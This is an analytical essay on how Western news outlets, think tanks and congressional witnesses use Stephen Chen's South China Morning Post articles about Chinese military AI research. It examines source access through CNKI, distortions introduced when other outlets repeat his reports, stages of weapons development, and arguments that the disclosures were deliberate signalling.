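# How Western analysts and officials use Stephen Chen's reporting on Chinese military AI

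## What Chen's articles are and why Western readers depend on them

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Much of the Chinese research he covers is military, and some of it involves artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hunt submarines, resist radar jamming or help commanders make decisions. He often bases an article on a single paper in a Chinese-language engineering journal. Few people in Washington or Brussels will read that paper, so Western news outlets, think tanks and officials who want to cite it tend to rely on Chen's account in English. The account's value as evidence depends on how Chen and his newspaper produce it and whether anyone else can obtain the original paper.

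According to the SCMP's biography of him, Chen has worked there since 2006, investigates major research projects in China and has produced many exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". He was covering military AI by November 2018, when he reported that a Beijing university was recruiting teenagers to study AI weapons. In September 2025 alone he wrote about an AI-powered radar, an AI system for finding submarines, a naval defence against drone swarms and an AI-driven "kill web" that he compared to Skynet, the machine enemy in the Terminator films. In January 2026 he wrote about a drone that fires an infantry rifle, and in April 2026 about underwater drones nearly 20 metres long.

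Military AI is a small part of what Chen publishes. The SCMP's feed of his work holds 43 articles dated from 15 August 2025 to 5 April 2026. Judging by their headlines and opening lines, 26 deal mainly with weapons or other military technology, and only four of those 26 mention AI there. The other 17 articles cover subjects such as gold deposits, thorium reactors and a potash railway in Laos.

### How an article is made

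*AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, which Chen published in September 2025, is typical. Chen retold the findings of a study for general readers and named the journal, the lead engineer and the engineer's institute. Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, had led the study, which appeared in *Electronics Optics & Control* in August. The AI system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and water temperature and salinity. It builds a live picture of underwater activity and makes decisions in real time. According to the research, this could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. Chen added that the era of the "invisible" submarine may be ending.

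The newspaper ran the article with a photograph of a US nuclear submarine off Colombia and a caption about President Trump's quarrel with a Russian official, which has no evident connection with Meng's work. Its subheading also reversed Chen's figure, stating that the technology "could prevent one in 20 from escaping attack", when Chen had written that only one in 20 would escape.

The headlines on Chen's articles often mention a military use or an American target, even where the research is more modest. In December 2025, Chen reported a test in which one unmanned aircraft located another and docked with it to refuel. According to the headline, the test extended the range of China's drone swarms to the "US homeland". In June 2026, *China's test flight of a giant coil array* (Chen, 2026) described an airborne electromagnetic detection system, a type of equipment geologists use for surveying,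 under a headline about detecting nuclear submarines. One exception is the April 2026 headline on underwater drones, which reported a lead scientist's denial that China was targeting the US West Coast.

Other articles draw on different material. *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'*, from 2018, started from an announcement on the website of the Beijing Institute of Technology, which had picked 27 boys and four girls from more than 5,000 candidates for a course on intelligent weapons. Chen then interviewed a professor who had helped to screen them and who asked for anonymity. Anyone who cites Chen can check a paper-based article against the source paper. The announcement was public too, but nobody outside the newsroom can check what the unnamed professor said, so readers have to trust Chen's account of the interview.

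In spring 2025, Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, criticized the paper-based type of article as a genre. Its article *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* described science stories "based entirely on a single paper" and argued that they exaggerate early-stage work. It attributed most of them to "a tiny group" of reporters and deliberately named no one. Chen is the best-known practitioner of a house style, and his editors deserve some of the praise and blame he attracts.

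### Getting at the source paper

A reader in Brussels who wants to check the 5 per cent has no link to follow, because the SCMP, as Pekingnology complained, does not embed links to external sources. The article gives the journal's name in English and the engineer's name in Roman letters, which could stand for several different combinations of Chinese characters.

The next place to look is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the database that holds most Chinese journal papers. Xie, another SCMP reporter, wrote in April 2022 that it covered more than 90 per cent of the journals published in mainland China. Searching it is free, but reading the papers is not, according to *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方* ("How to find Chinese journal articles and papers"), a guide from Japan's National Diet Library updated in September 2026. Xie reported that even the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's top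 research organisation, was giving up its CNKI subscription because of the cost.

Pekingnology's author calls the need for a subscription and Chinese keywords an "insurmountable" barrier for most English-speaking readers. That seems right for the general public but too strong for professionals. East View, which sells CNKI's journals database to Western libraries, offers an English-language portal, and most of the papers behind these SCMP stories carry an official English title and abstract, according to Pekingnology. A think tank researcher with a good library could probably find Meng's abstract in an afternoon, though a reporter on deadline at a defence website probably would not try.

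Then someone has to understand the paper. Machine translation has made this much easier, but it does not show whether an author is influential or a journal is any good. Lyle Morris, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Asia Society, writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026) that Chinese defence-industry journals can be so technical that only mathematicians or engineers can follow them. For decades, he notes, the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service helped with such problems by translating foreign news, speeches and military writing, and universities and libraries could buy the translations. The CIA ended the main public subscription in 2013, and by 2016 the successor organisation had become largely inaccessible to people outside government. No public service of that size has replaced it, which leaves more room for a newspaper whose reporters read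 Chinese journals and write about them in English.

China's own restrictions are part of the access problem. CNKI, a Chinese research database, told foreign customers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* that it would suspend part of their access from 1 April 2023, citing new rules on sending data abroad. China's internet regulator had already been investigating the company for months over "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, the South China Morning Post reported in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. Western research may also have played a part. The Wall Street Journal reported that US think tank studies built on such databases had alarmed Beijing. It mentioned Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which confirmed that it had received notice in March of changes to its access.

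The 2023 CNKI suspension did little to change how easily foreign readers could obtain journal papers like Meng's, the kind of source Chen uses. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), written by librarians, said foreign users could no longer download theses, conference proceedings, patents or statistics, but did not list journal papers. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* described the journals database, the largest in CNKI, as "fully accessible" throughout. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) likened China's data restrictions as a whole to the United States closing JSTOR, its best-known academic archive, and two big business databases to outsiders at once, but that comparison does not hold for the journal papers Chen uses.

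Most of the suspended material has since returned. The University of California's digital library (CDL) reported in *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) that theses, census data and statistical yearbooks were back by April 2024. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which the distributor kept updating, still listed patents as suspended after the other databases had reopened. CDL also reported that, because of a separate copyright problem, CNKI had withdrawn some articles from its journals database and they no longer appeared in searches. A fact-checker might therefore be unable to find a paper that Chen had read.

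As of late 2026, a foreign subscriber can read most Chinese journals, on terms that Beijing can change. Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, calls this access "selective, revocable". Access to military sources is more restricted. Morris reports that *China Military Science*, one of the most authoritative journals of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), appears to be no longer available to the public, and that rules of February 2025 ban spreading undisclosed information about defence technology online. Researchers who still publish in open engineering journals presumably include only what they think they are allowed to show.

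### What one newsroom chooses

Chen's articles introduce English-speaking readers to Chinese research. Without them, most of these readers would never hear of Meng Hao. Even Pekingnology calls the SCMP "the most essential global source for news on China today" before turning to the faults. Mainland China has no strong English-language news platform, and visa restrictions keep many foreign correspondents out.

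The case against Chen's reporting starts with selection. Somebody picked Meng's paper out of a database that, by East View's count, holds more than 60 million articles. Pekingnology's author objects to an "overwhelming focus" on research with possible military uses, and points out that neither the SCMP nor other major English-language outlets routinely cover Western research in this way. As a result, readers encounter Chinese science mainly as a threat. Of the 43 stories counted, 26 are military, which fits the complaint, though Chen also writes a good deal about other subjects. The count cannot show whether the selection misrepresents Chinese research, because nobody has compared it with a fair sample of what the journals print.

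For citation purposes the trouble with selection is rather narrow. One paper shows that one team in China worked on a problem and published a result. It does not show that many teams are doing so, or that the PLA wants the product. Claims of that kind need a wider sample, and several organisations have collected one:

- RAND (2026), an American research institute, analysed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA affiliations.
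- CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on thousands of the PLA's published requests for proposals, which are better evidence of what the armed forces want to buy.
- Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for a story that AsiaOne ran as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), so the SCMP is not even the only newsroom reading this literature.

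These studies weaken the idea that the West depends on Chen, since specialists who read Chinese do not need him. But the studies are slow to appear. RAND's sample ended in July 2025 and the paper came out in March 2026; CSET's ended in December 2024 and the report came out in February 2026. Chen reported on Meng's August study in English by mid-September. The people who do depend on him need information quickly and cannot read the Chinese originals, including most defence reporters and a fair number of policy staff.

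### Three stages of development

Whether a claim about a Chinese weapon should worry anyone depends largely on how far the technology has developed. It may be an idea or a simulation, a tested prototype, or a system in service with the armed forces. Chen's articles cover all of these stages, and the raw numbers look equally impressive at each.

His November 2025 story about Starlink, the American satellite internet service, belongs to the first. Chinese researchers had simulated large-scale electronic warfare against the network without flying any jammers. A simulation shows what problem a team is working on and what it thinks a solution would require, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

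The rifle-carrying drone of January 2026 had reached the second stage. According to the study that Chen reported, it hovered at 10 metres and fired 20 single rounds at a board 50 centimetres square, 100 metres away, and every shot hit. The machine and the result were real, but the test took place on a range, against a target that could not return fire. The AI radar of September 2025 is a weaker example of the same stage. It flew, but on an unidentified aircraft and with what Chen called "limited data" disclosed.

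Examples of systems in service are harder to give, because armed forces seldom announce when a weapon becomes usable. The CJ-1000, a hypersonic cruise missile, comes close. The PLA drove it through Tiananmen Square in the parade of 3 September 2025, and Chen wrote about it later that month. The parade didn't show how many missiles exist or how well they work. A product launch by an arms maker is even weaker evidence that a system is in service. Reuters reported, in a story that BusinessWorld published, that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that runs on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. The unveiling showed that the company had a product to display, but not whether any unit had received it.

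Technologies rarely move from one stage to the next. Pekingnology cites a 2022 Chinese government survey in which only 3.9 per cent of university invention patents had reached industrial use. The figure does not apply directly to Meng's employer, a defence institute that presumably works closer to production than a university. Still, it is a reason to assume by default that a technology described in a journal paper will not advance beyond that stage.

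The verbs in headlines often hide how early the work is. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post ran a story by Chen under a headline in which China "fields" a prototype of a global missile defence system. "Fields" suggests equipment that soldiers already have, but Chen wrote in the second paragraph that the platform, which processes early-warning data, was "still in its early stages of development". In April 2026 the newspaper used "deploys" for a battlefield AI in a command tent. A month later Chao Kong, one of Chen's colleagues, gave a more cautious account. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Kong reported that China's weapons designers work on classified networks that have no connection to the public internet and that today's large language models mostly cannot enter, so many experiments with AI in defence engineering are still exploratory.

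## How news outlets repeat the articles

When other outlets pick up one of Chen's articles, they usually work from his English text and do not consult the Chinese original. Some retell it carefully and some do not, but nearly all depend on the same report, so ten outlets repeating a claim are no better evidence for it than one. Three of Chen's articles, from 2018, 2021 and 2025, show how claims change when outlets repeat them.

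### The weapons course

Chen's 2018 article on the AI weapons course started from a public announcement by the Beijing Institute of Technology, which launched the course for 31 recruits at the headquarters of the arms maker Norinco. Chen added from the brochure that each student would have two mentors, one from a university and one from the defence industry, and would choose a speciality such as electronics or weapon design before moving to a defence laboratory.

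Business Insider syndicated the article under a milder title, *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots for the military*. The "killer bots" of the original headline do not appear in the body of the article. The closest reference is a comment from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called the course "a very bad idea" and hoped the students would start by watching *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of cheap drones massacre people. The SCMP illustrated Chen's article with an image from the film.

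The institute's own later descriptions are much drier. In its *Application to Establish an Undergraduate Major* (2019), the Beijing Institute of Technology told China's education ministry that it had set up an experimental class in "intelligent unmanned systems" in 2018 and wanted to offer a full degree in the subject. A March 2020 report by the institute calls what is probably the same class "intelligent electromechanical systems". Neither name includes the word "weapons", which appears in Chen's translation of the course title. Most of the proposed degree's core courses cover ordinary engineering subjects, such as circuits, mechanics, signal processing and automatic control, and a few cover AI, data mining and guidance.

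The class did have a military purpose, so Chen had the substance right, and the headline added the killer robots and the "children". According to the 2020 report, the class aimed to supply talent for national defence and "civil-military integration", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between the two sectors. The proposed degree belongs to the official weapons category, and the institute expected 28 of its 30 graduates a year to join five state-owned defence groups. In its 2022 application for a national teaching prize, the institute boasted that the share of its weapons graduates taking defence jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2010 to 85 per cent in 2018.

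Other outlets described the students as even younger than Chen had. He wrote that they were "aged 18 and under", so any number of them could have been 18. The Register's *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* (2018) described them as "all under 18 years old". Business Insider's own rewrite, *China is said to be recruiting an elite group of 'patriotic' kids*, made the same change and ran a 2015 photograph of a small child handling a pistol beside a Chinese soldier. The change made every student a minor, and made a story about an undergraduate course read more like one about child soldiers.

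Some outlets also misreported the number of students. Fudzilla's *Chinese kids building AI weapons* (2018) gave it as "more than 27 boys and four girls", while Computing's *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons* omitted the girls and reported 27 students. Samson's *China Recruits Their Brightest Children to Help Develop 'Killer Robots'* (2018) reported the ages correctly, but its headline was as lurid as the original.

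The Register and Business Insider were the more careful of these. The Register chose a fairly sober headline and explained China's national AI strategy. Business Insider wrote that "the school's website said, according to the Post", which shows readers that it was relying on the Post's account of the website. Neither outlet added anything about the course to Chen's reporting, and both left out Russell's criticism and the Chinese foreign ministry's reply, which Chen had included. The school's website was free to read, so subscription costs cannot explain why nobody seems to have checked it, but language and deadlines probably can.

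### The underwater drone

In July 2021, Chen's South China Morning Post article *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* described a field test of an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV). Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University had just published a paper about the military-funded work in the university's journal. According to Chen, the test took place in 2010. The UUV patrolled a programmed route about 10 metres below the surface, and the researchers had placed a mock craft elsewhere that imitated a submarine's noise. When the UUV picked up the sound, it switched to combat mode and, with no human involved, fired an unarmed torpedo that hit the target.

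Chen wrote only that the test took place "in or near" the Taiwan Strait. The researchers had not stated the location, so he inferred it from partial coordinates on a map. He also wrote that it was unclear why China had released the details, though he mentioned the tension over Taiwan immediately afterward.

The Times of London was less cautious, judging by a passage that a user of the pilots' forum PPRuNe posted under *Heading back to the South China Sea*. It said without qualification that the experiments took place in the strait, and suggested that China was revealing them "apparently to send a signal" about the risks of defending the island. Analysts call this signalling, which means deliberately revealing a capability in order to influence what a rival believes or does. That explanation is possible, but Chen had offered no evidence for it beyond the timing, and university researchers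 have many ordinary reasons to publish.

DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021) quotes the Harbin paper as if its writer had read it, but the English matches Chen's word for word, so the quotation almost certainly came from the SCMP. Futurism's *China developed autonomous killer robot submarines* uses the same sentence. Readers who compared the two articles might think both newsrooms had seen the paper.

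The most thorough treatment came from The War Zone, an American defence news site. Its *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* repeated the claim at length and then listed what was missing. Chen had not explained how the UUV distinguished between types of target after its sonar detected something, what powered it or how well it performed. Nobody could confirm the location.

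The torpedo's size was also unknown. A full-size torpedo would need a large vehicle, perhaps like the US Navy's 51-foot Orca, which was still in development in 2021 and would at first carry no weapons. China's rough equivalent, the HSU-001, became publicly known only in 2019. A full-size torpedo launch in 2010 therefore looks doubtful, although The War Zone acknowledged that the torpedo might have been small.

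The War Zone then reported the doubts of David Hambling, a technology journalist who had covered the story in Forbes. Hambling thought it unlikely that an academic institute would handle even an unarmed weapon in early tests, and suggested that the researchers might have simulated the entire launch. The War Zone was not convinced, because the university began in 1953 as a military engineering institute and still has close ties to the PLA. I would still give Hambling's point some weight, because military ties explain why a university might work on such a weapon but do not establish that this university fired it.

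Hambling had also looked for the paper and found that the journal's website did not list it, so nobody could compare Chen's account with the original. The War Zone suggested that a classified study might not be listed. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's article, which said the study was declassified by being published in the journal. A simpler explanation would be that the website lagged behind the printed issue.

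The War Zone's broadest warning was that the SCMP had previously published stories about extraordinary Chinese weapons that never appeared. It gave two examples from Hambling, a weather-modifying radar and a laser assault rifle. A year later, the site repeated the warning in nearly the same words in *China's Nuclear Powered Super Long-Range Torpedo Concept Fits Concerning Pattern*, which covered an SCMP story about a conceptual design for a torpedo with a disposable reactor. This time the site reported that efforts to find the research paper had failed. It also noted that the SCMP gave the running time as 200 hours in one place and 400 in another, and it asked nuclear reactor experts for their opinion.

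The War Zone's warning is a good reason not to treat an SCMP story as proof that hardware exists. But The War Zone gave only two examples, too few to show how often reported weapons never appear, and it did not tie them to Chen or any other reporter. A weapon that never appears may also have begun as a real research project.

Other outlets were less cautious. The War Zone wrote that China's UUV "may already have been tested in the strategically vital Taiwan Strait". Days later, Maritime Direct's *China had submarine-killing drone over a decade ago* (2021) said that China "may already have deployed one" in the same "strategically vital" strait. The wording is so close that Maritime Direct probably borrowed it. "Deployed" may have meant only that the UUV was put in the water, but most readers of a defence story will take it to mean that the weapon is in service.

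### One submarine in 20

Several outlets misreported the escape figure in the September 2025 article on Meng Hao's anti-submarine system. Chen put a submarine's chance of escape at 5 per cent, or one in 20. The SCMP's subheading reversed this. Taken literally, it means that the system stops one submarine in 20 and as many as 19 escape.

Aliyeva (2025), in *China doubts artificial intelligence use in submarines*, made a different mistake for the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews, writing that AI may reduce a crew's chances of survival "by up to 5%". Chen had reported a reduction *to* 5 per cent. If a submarine would otherwise have had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of survival, losing five percentage points would leave it with 75 per cent, whereas Chen's version would leave it with 5. Aliyeva later contradicts the mistaken figure by giving the correct one, one in twenty, and nothing in the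 article supports the headline about China having doubts.

*China's AI Technology Threatens To Dominate Submarines In Sea War*, from the Indonesian outlet VOI, has "to only 5 percent" in its first sentence but "by up to 5 percent" shortly afterwards. *AI may cut submarine's survival chance to 5%* (2025), from Report, another Azerbaijani outlet, avoids the problem by staying close to the SCMP's wording. *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%*, from the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, also gets the number right.

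Even the correct number means little unless readers know the submarines' chance of escape without the AI, which neither Azernews nor Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, reported. If that chance was already only 15 per cent in the study's scenario, a fall to 5 per cent would be useful but hardly revolutionary.

The heise online article *Only 5 percent chance of escape* also omitted the system's stage of development, telling German technology readers that Chinese scientists "have developed" an AI capable of tracking camouflaged submarines. Despite its headline, Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* was more careful and attributed the 5 per cent figure to simulations.

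Deutsche Welle's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) did more with the study than any of these. It credited the SCMP, named the journal and made clear that the result came from computer simulations. It also converted a 5 per cent chance of escape into a 95 per cent detection rate. These are not quite the same, because Chen's figure covered submarines that escape "detection and attack", and a submarine that a helicopter finds can still survive if the attack fails. If the system detected 95 per cent of submarines, more than 5 per cent could survive.

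DW opened its coverage with psychological warfare and later asserted, without citing a source, that news of such studies is "intended to anchor China's strategic superiority in the public perception". Meng's team had published in a Chinese trade journal, and the study reached a wide English-speaking audience because a Hong Kong newspaper chose to write about it. This could still be signalling, but it would be an odd way to do it. In its introduction, DW asked whether the system was a real threat or "just a bluff". It left out the most ordinary possibility, that some engineers ran a simulation and published an honest but optimistic result.

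DW did consult an outside expert, Paul Schmitt, who is affiliated with the US Naval War College and spoke in a personal capacity. He said AI could make submarine hunting more successful by combining data from many sensors, but that this was difficult in practice because the underwater environment is so complex. He added that a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now. These remarks are sensible, but they concern the technology in general, and nothing in DW's account suggests that Schmitt had read Meng's paper or could judge its assumptions. DW also cited unnamed "German security experts", who made only the general point that hunters and submarines are locked in a game of cat and mouse.

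*Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026), written six months later for a US congressional commission, gives a better measure of China's anti-submarine capabilities, which it judges "uneven but improving". China is building layers of detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but remains much more limited beyond it. The United States keeps major advantages in stealth and experience, although Erickson thinks they are eroding. This assessment is much more modest than the figure of 19 submarines in 20, and it shows that China's capabilities vary by location, which a single percentage cannot show.

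### What careful repetition adds

The War Zone and DW added details missing from Chen's headline, including a list of gaps, comparable American systems, the word "simulations" and a named expert. These details give readers of either article good reason to be less impressed by the claim. But neither outlet confirmed it, because that required reading the source paper, which neither had.

Many readers will not reach the doubts. The War Zone's 2021 headline stated that China tested the drone, hedged only by the word "Report" at the end, and Hambling's objections came well past the middle of the article. The article then ended by saying that, if the report was true, "we can only imagine what they have now". In DW's story, Schmitt appeared under the fourth subheading, after passages on nuclear deterrence and Taiwan. People who see a story in a feed or search results may read only the headline,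 and a writer quickly adapting it for another site is likely to use only the opening. Maritime Direct's headline and opening paragraphs use The War Zone's phrasing but leave out its doubts.

Even for those who read to the end, the caveat is harder to remember than the headline. A drone that finds a submarine and torpedoes it is easy to picture, while "The paper is not on the journal's website" gives readers a reason for doubt but nothing else to picture. Stating the stage of development at the top would work better and need not take much room. The War Zone did it with one word, "Concept", in its 2022 headline on the nuclear-powered torpedo.

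## How analysts and officials cite the articles

Readers of rewritten news stories often can't tell where a sentence came from. Think tank papers and congressional testimony usually have notes that show which claims depend on Chen and whether the writer had another source for them. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, is a good test case. She commented on one of Chen's stories within days of its publication and cited it in a research paper less than two years later.

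### The 912 Project

Chen's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era* appeared on 22 July 2018. Scientists involved in the work told him that China was developing large, fairly cheap unmanned submarines that could scout, lay mines or even make suicide attacks on enemy vessels. They said the submarines were aimed particularly at US forces in the South China Sea and the western Pacific, and Chen reported that deployment was expected in the early 2020s. The scientists also said that the submarines would begin with simple tasks and would not entirely replace crewed ones, and that commanders would still decide whether to attack. This last point is slightly at odds with Chen's statement that the submarines could complete missions "without human intervention", though a scouting mission needs no decision to attack.

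One of the scientists, Lin Yang, was the marine technology equipment director at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told the SCMP on the record, "Yes, we are doing it," according to the Philippine news site Inquirer's *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage'* (2018). The American defence site Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* identified Lin as the head of the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop new military underwater robots by 2021. The National Interest's *We've Got the Details on China's Submarine Drones* noted that 2021 would be the centenary of the Chinese Communist Party.

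The story relied on what Lin and other researchers had told Chen, and there was no journal paper to check. A sceptical reader could only try to contact Lin, and neither Defense One nor The National Interest mentions doing so. Both cited Kania's opinion instead, one quoting her directly and the other drawing mostly on her Twitter posts.

Kania told Defense One that it was "quite striking" for a senior Chinese scientist to discuss a classified programme in an English-language publication. She said the unusual openness "presumably" reflected the disclosure's value "for signaling and deterrent purposes". She added that it was hard to judge whether the story was true or how far the work had got, so such accounts "should be assessed critically but taken seriously".

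Kania's advice is sensible but doesn't say what an analyst should do next. In practice, it probably means treating the story as a reason to look for other evidence and, until some turns up, telling readers that the claim comes from one newspaper. Her later paper shows how far she followed this advice.

### Two notes in a Brookings paper

*"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, cited Chen in two of its 140 notes. The first, note 71, concerns the 912 Project. Kania wrote that the Chinese navy and defence industry were "reportedly" developing AI-enabled submarines through "a classified military program disclosed in English-language reporting". Chen's July 2018 article is the only source in the note.

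"Reportedly" and the mention of English-language reporting give readers fair warning, but someone who skips the notes could easily think there are several reports when there is only one. "Disclosed" also implies that the programme exists. The citation supports only the claim that Chen reported that a named scientist, in a position to know, had confirmed the programme.

Another note to the same sentence cites, "for context", a 2019 Chinese journal article on how UUVs and submarines might operate together, with a link to CNKI. The article is good evidence that Chinese engineers publish on the subject, but Kania does not present it as confirmation of the 912 Project, and Chen was her only source for the programme's name and its secrecy.

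Note 73, on the Beijing Institute of Technology's weapons course, is different. Kania states that the institute had recruited 31 students, cites a Chinese-language article from a website called Security Reference, and then adds Chen's story as "media reporting on the topic". Readers who know Chinese can check the claim without relying on Chen, and others can read his version. The claim might well be correct even if his article contained an error.

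A Chinese-language source is not necessarily independent of Chen's reporting. His story is dated 8 November 2018 and the Security Reference article 9 November, so the article may have drawn on the institute's announcement, on Chen, or on both. Its title gives the same numbers of men and women, but that doesn't show which source it used. The uncertainty matters little here because the institute's own later documents confirm that the class existed, but a link to the original announcement would have been better.

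The paper's argument depends little on either note. Kania wrote that outsiders could not assess "with high confidence" how mature China's AI weapons were, or say whether and how widely the PLA had fielded the more autonomous ones. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, and she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded anything that fully met this definition. Assessment is difficult partly because nobody can tell from a vehicle's appearance whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled.

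Kania judged that full autonomy for submarines appeared to be "a long-term objective" and that AI for detecting targets and advising crews was more feasible in the meantime. She did not include Chen's date of the early 2020s. She therefore relied on Chen for the claim that a programme existed, but made her own, more cautious judgement about its stage of development. That seems reasonable, because a scientist who runs a programme knows whether it exists but is a poor source on when it will be finished.

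Kania also thought that the PLA's capabilities "very likely extend well beyond" what open sources reveal. She recommended large-scale government support for translating Chinese military and technical writing, which she said US researchers and intelligence agencies used too little. More translation would make it easier to check an article like the one on Meng Hao's submarine study, but it would help less with the 912 Project, where the evidence was an interview.

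### Was the interview a signal?

The signalling argument starts from Lin's interview, which is the only part of it on record. It assumes that someone must have allowed him to discuss a classified programme, and that whoever did wanted foreigners to hear about it and be deterred.

In a tweet that The National Interest quoted, Kania wrote that, assuming Lin was not about to face charges under China's security laws, "he must have received official permission". Her guess is reasonable, since a scientist at a state institute takes a serious risk by discussing secret work with a reporter. But neither outlet reported any sign of this permission, such as an official repeating the claim or Lin giving similar interviews elsewhere.

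Permission would not establish the purpose either. An institute might approve an interview to impress the ministries that fund it, or because it no longer considered the broad outline sensitive. "Yes, we are doing it" also sounds like a reply to a reporter who already had the story, and Kania described Lin as willing to "confirm" it. If Chen approached Lin, Chen at least partly chose the timing and the audience, and Beijing may simply not have objected.

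Defense One offered some support for the signalling reading by placing the interview within a recent push by Chinese media to publicise naval technology. One of its examples, a report in the state newspaper China Daily of Xi Jinping giving a speech on top of a new submarine, fits that reading well. The others, remote-controlled rescue and salvage vehicles and a planned rescue ship, fit it less well because they seem unlikely to intimidate the US Navy.

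Beijing's public reaction is harder to explain. On 24 July, two days after Chen's story, Asia Times reported that the Chinese military had called foreign speculation about the submarines "overblown and confrontational". The only Chinese source it named for this claim was the Global Times, a state-linked newspaper, which accused foreign media of promoting the idea of a China threat. An unnamed naval expert told the paper that China was a long way from putting such a submarine into service, even if experiments with one had begun.

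The Global Times, a state-linked newspaper, played the weapon down almost at once, which would be odd if officials had arranged the interview to deter the United States. Beijing may have wanted to worry the US Navy while keeping everyone else calm, or the Global Times may not have known what Lin's superiors intended. But such flexible explanations would fit silence or boasting equally well, so the newspaper's reaction is hardly evidence that the interview was meant as a deterrent.

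Asia Times also took the Global Times's remark that China was one of many countries developing unmanned submarines as a tacit admission that the 912 Project existed. The remark confirms only that China was working on such vessels, not that the project existed or that Lin had described it accurately.

Even a genuine signal would be weak evidence of how far the submarine had been developed, because a government might reveal a strong weapon or exaggerate a weak one to deter a rival. The National Interest suggested in 2018 that China might want the programme to look more advanced than it was. Kania similarly warned in the Brookings paper that reports in Chinese state and state-linked media might be intended to mislead.

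The argument applies less well to journal papers than to interviews. In 2021 DroneDJ wrote that nobody knew why China had "decided to reveal" its underwater attack drone, as if the Harbin paper had been a government announcement. Chen had encouraged this reading by writing in the South China Morning Post that the paper's publication had partially declassified a secret project. Official permission is if anything more plausible here than in Lin's case, because someone presumably checked the military-funded paper for secrets before publication. But officials can clear a paper for publication without intending to send Washington a message.

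The main difficulty with reading the Harbin paper as a signal is its audience. Lin was speaking to an English-language newspaper and must have known that foreigners would read it. The Harbin team, like Meng Hao's, was writing for Chinese readers, and its test was 11 years old. Officials who wanted to send a signal through such a paper would have had to count on Chen, or somebody like him, to notice it. That is possible, since Chinese officials surely know that the SCMP covers these journals, but the routine release of old research explains the facts at least as well.

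Kania also drew an inference from language after China Daily quoted a senior missile designer on the high level of AI in future cruise missiles. She thought the quote's appearance in English suggested that the information was meant for Westerners. That inference is stronger for China Daily than for anything in the SCMP, because China Daily is a state newspaper that publishes in English partly to reach foreigners. When Chen reports on a research paper, the English is his own, so it is not evidence of what the Chinese researchers intended.

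### Testimony to Congress

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, invites outside experts to its hearings. Their written statements give their own views, not the commission's findings. Three of these statements, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, differ in whether and how they use Chen's reporting. They are too few to show how often Congress hears claims that come from him, and a citation in testimony does not mean that any official believed the claim or acted on it.

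Stokes (2024), Kania's colleague at CNAS, cited Chen once in the testimony *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Stokes suggested that the PLA might use AI to improve targeting and allocate scarce artillery, and gave as an example "a news report from April 2023" of the PLA testing an AI system for artillery targeting. The note cites only Chen's article, whose headline is about long-range artillery that "can hit a person 16km away".

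Stokes handled this with some care, identifying the source to commissioners as a "news report" and leaving out the 16 kilometres and the person. Saying that the report "showed" the test is a little strong, since without a second source it is only a claim that one took place. But Stokes had already raised the possibility on other grounds and used the example to illustrate it, so the argument would stand if Chen's article were wrong. Stokes also testified that public information about the PLA fielding specific AI systems "remains sparse", and that none of its weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy.

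In *China's Undersea Warfare* (2023), Kirchberger, an analyst at Kiel University's Institute for Security Policy, cited an older article by Chen for remarks that Tu Liangcheng, a professor in Wuhan, made in 2016. Tu said that China was "desperately" trying to gain the ability to track foreign nuclear submarines but was "30 years behind" the United States in detecting them. He also complained of a staff shortage and pressure for a quick breakthrough.

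None of this concerns AI, but it suggests that Western analysts don't go to Chen only for threats. Here a European specialist used his reporting to tell an American commission about a Chinese weakness. The remarks were already about seven years old by the time of the hearing, although Kirchberger gave the year. The testimony opens with a note on sources, which lists news reports alongside Chinese journal articles, satellite imagery and interviews with practitioners. Kirchberger warns there that the gap between public and classified knowledge is "likely considerable".

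*China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026) covers the same subject as the 912 Project story but does not mention the project or cite Stephen Chen. The Chen cited in one note is Chen Chuaren of Asian Military Review. Horowitz relied largely on open-source naval analysts, trade publications and a US Army database for information on China's UUVs. Much of this evidence concerns vehicles seen in parades, at arms fairs or in satellite images.

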